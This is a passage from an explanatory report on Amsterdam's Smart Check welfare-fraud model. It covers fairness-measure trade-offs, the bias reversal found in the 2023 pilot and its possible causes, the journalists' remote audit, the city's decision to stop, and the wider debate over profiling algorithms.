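When groups have different base rates, the gaps between them on different bias measures can't all be zero at once, but they can all shrink. The mathematics therefore doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' description of the side effects as unavoidable, or its claim that reducing bias on one measure will "always" increase it on another when base rates differ.

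Suppose the city finds a feature that makes the model better at spotting errors in Dutch applications, and it raises the cutoff slightly for everyone else. With the same base rates as before, the results might be:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | New gap | Old gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 38.0% | 48.0% | 10.0 points | 18.5 points |
| False positive rate | 25.1% | 39.2% | 14.1 points | 18.0 points |
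| False positive share | 13.3% | 15.8% | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 35.0% | 32.9% | 2.1 points | 6.3 points |

Every gap is smaller, and the model wrongly flags fewer people in both groups. A separate cutoff by nationality might well be illegal, but the example is only meant to show that such a result is mathematically possible. A team that believes every improvement makes something else equally worse may stop looking for a better model too soon.

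The city could also have avoided the harm to parents by calculating weights for combinations of nationality and parenthood, although some of those groups would have been small because there were only 3,400 records.

### The bias reverses

The city ran the pilot for several months in spring and summer 2023, and the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, flagged applicants could be investigated.

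Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, false positives fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. It provides no figures for these claims. Lighthouse Reports based its analysis on results that the city itself had calculated, so its account of the model's performance is more convincing.

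The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that they did, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could only compare the model with caseworkers from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

### What went wrong?

The cutoff probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Suppose that half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants need investigation, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. A score at the cutoff of 0.56 then means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Multiplying by 7/93 to reflect the lower base rate gives odds of about 0.096 to 1 among real applicants, or a probability of about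 9%. The city would therefore have been flagging people whose applications were much more likely than not to be sound. To flag only applicants with at least a 56% chance of needing investigation, it would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94.

Raising the cutoff would have been easy, but it might not have removed the bias. The first model was also tested on ordinary applications, and in that test it was biased against men and non-Dutch applicants, so the low base rate alone can't explain why the bias reversed.

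Subjective labels are another possible cause. The city acknowledged that different people could interpret "investigation-worthy" differently, so the model may have learned caseworkers' prejudices. Subjective judgments also affect how bias is measured, because a flag counts as wrong when an investigator finds nothing. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 50 in each group have made a mistake. If investigators search the non-Dutch files harder, they may find all 50 mistakes there but only 40 in the Dutch files. The records will then show 60 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and 50 for non-Dutch applicants, and the model will look biased against the Dutch. Harsher treatment of non-Dutch applicants could therefore have produced some of the apparent bias against Dutch applicants that was found in the pilot and among caseworkers.

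Chance may also have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women in the pilot, the rate for women would be 22% higher. A gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. If it wrongly flagged twice as many of each, that figure would fall below 5%. But the analysis covered several characteristics, so at least one gap was more likely to appear by chance.

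The reweighting may also have overcorrected. The developers set the weights using past cases, and those weights could be too strong for new applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for both versions of the model on the training, test-run and pilot data, but still found the reversal hard to explain.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was a reasonable estimate. If the model wrongly flags 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the city would need about 6,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,600 applications every three months, that would take a year. But testing on a live system would harm the applicants it wrongly flagged.

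### What outsiders could check

The journalists at Lighthouse Reports had asked for the city's code and documents in January 2023, and the city handed them over immediately. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the two sides arranged remote access. The journalists wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group. *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that Lighthouse Reports knew of no earlier arrangement like it.

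This let outsiders confirm the city's findings on nationality and gender and discover the bias against parents, which the city's own tests had missed. Such checks are still uncommon. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system, notes that researchers have studied public-sector AI extensively but independently evaluated comparatively few systems in use.

Remote access still requires trusting the city, which could have altered the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, but the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding error, although the overall findings were the same. An independent body, such as a data protection authority, could run the tests instead. A city could also keep a fixed copy of its data and code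 for later audits.

Amsterdam's public disclosure was less reliable than its cooperation with journalists. When the city submitted the model to the register, it wrote that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and chose cases better than staff did. When the city last updated the entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot, the entry marked the algorithm as out of use but still contained both claims. It did not include the city's reason for stopping.

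### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was ending the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The council agreed in April 2024. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Governance worked as intended in one important respect, because the city had decided in advance to judge the model on both bias and effectiveness, and it acted on the results. But no test can provide certainty, and the city didn't require it of its caseworkers. The model's failure to outperform the caseworkers was a stronger reason to stop, because it left little benefit to justify the risk.

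In Rotterdam, a welfare model selected people for investigation from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a system with 500 decision trees and 315 features, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 people a year because of their scores, although the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. The model's code included a script to test whether some groups were over-represented among those flagged, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

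Rotterdam said it suspended the model after internal assessments found bias it couldn't remove. Rainforest Journalism Fund adds that outside auditors had found residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city later gave journalists the model but refused to share its training data, which they obtained only because the city had accidentally left the data in the code of a file of charts. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the biases before launch by examining the model's categories. Amsterdam did examine its model's features in advance, and ended live use within months.

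### Should the city have started at all?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that Smart Check had problems no adjustment could fix. He argued that equalising errors by nationality would not guarantee fairness for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and that the city could keep dividing applicants into smaller groups without ever ruling out bias. He also doubted that a government should be allowed to judge people by predicting behaviour "that fundamentally you cannot predict".

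In November 2023 de Zwart recommended that the city stop, partly because it had not shown that the model was necessary. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Someone wrongly flagged by that system might get an unnecessary letter rather than a home visit. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled discussing whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

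The argument about necessity is especially strong under Dutch equality law. A neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by suitable and necessary means, as Weerts explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. A method is necessary only if no less harmful one would work and its benefit is proportionate to the harm. Equalising a fairness measure can't show that either condition is met. If a model finds no more errors than caseworkers do and leads to more investigations, the city would struggle to justify it as necessary, even with no gap between groups on that measure.

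Some critics object to every system of this kind. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on government algorithms that profile people by risk, and for agencies to stop using them immediately, as van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026).

The people who worked on Smart Check reply that stopping the model doesn't stop the bias. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found biased, and that de Zwart's objection about overlapping groups applies to them too. This is a good argument for testing caseworkers, but it doesn't show that the city should have replaced them with a model that performed no better. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, now rules out using AI to assess welfare applications.

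Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, proposed adding random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to see whether bias affects whom staff investigate. Random checks would also provide the representative data that Smart Check's developers lacked. But they would subject many people to scrutiny without cause. And if 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 checks would find only about 30 cases, too few to compare groups reliably. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers, so it still couldn't show that applicants were better off without the model.
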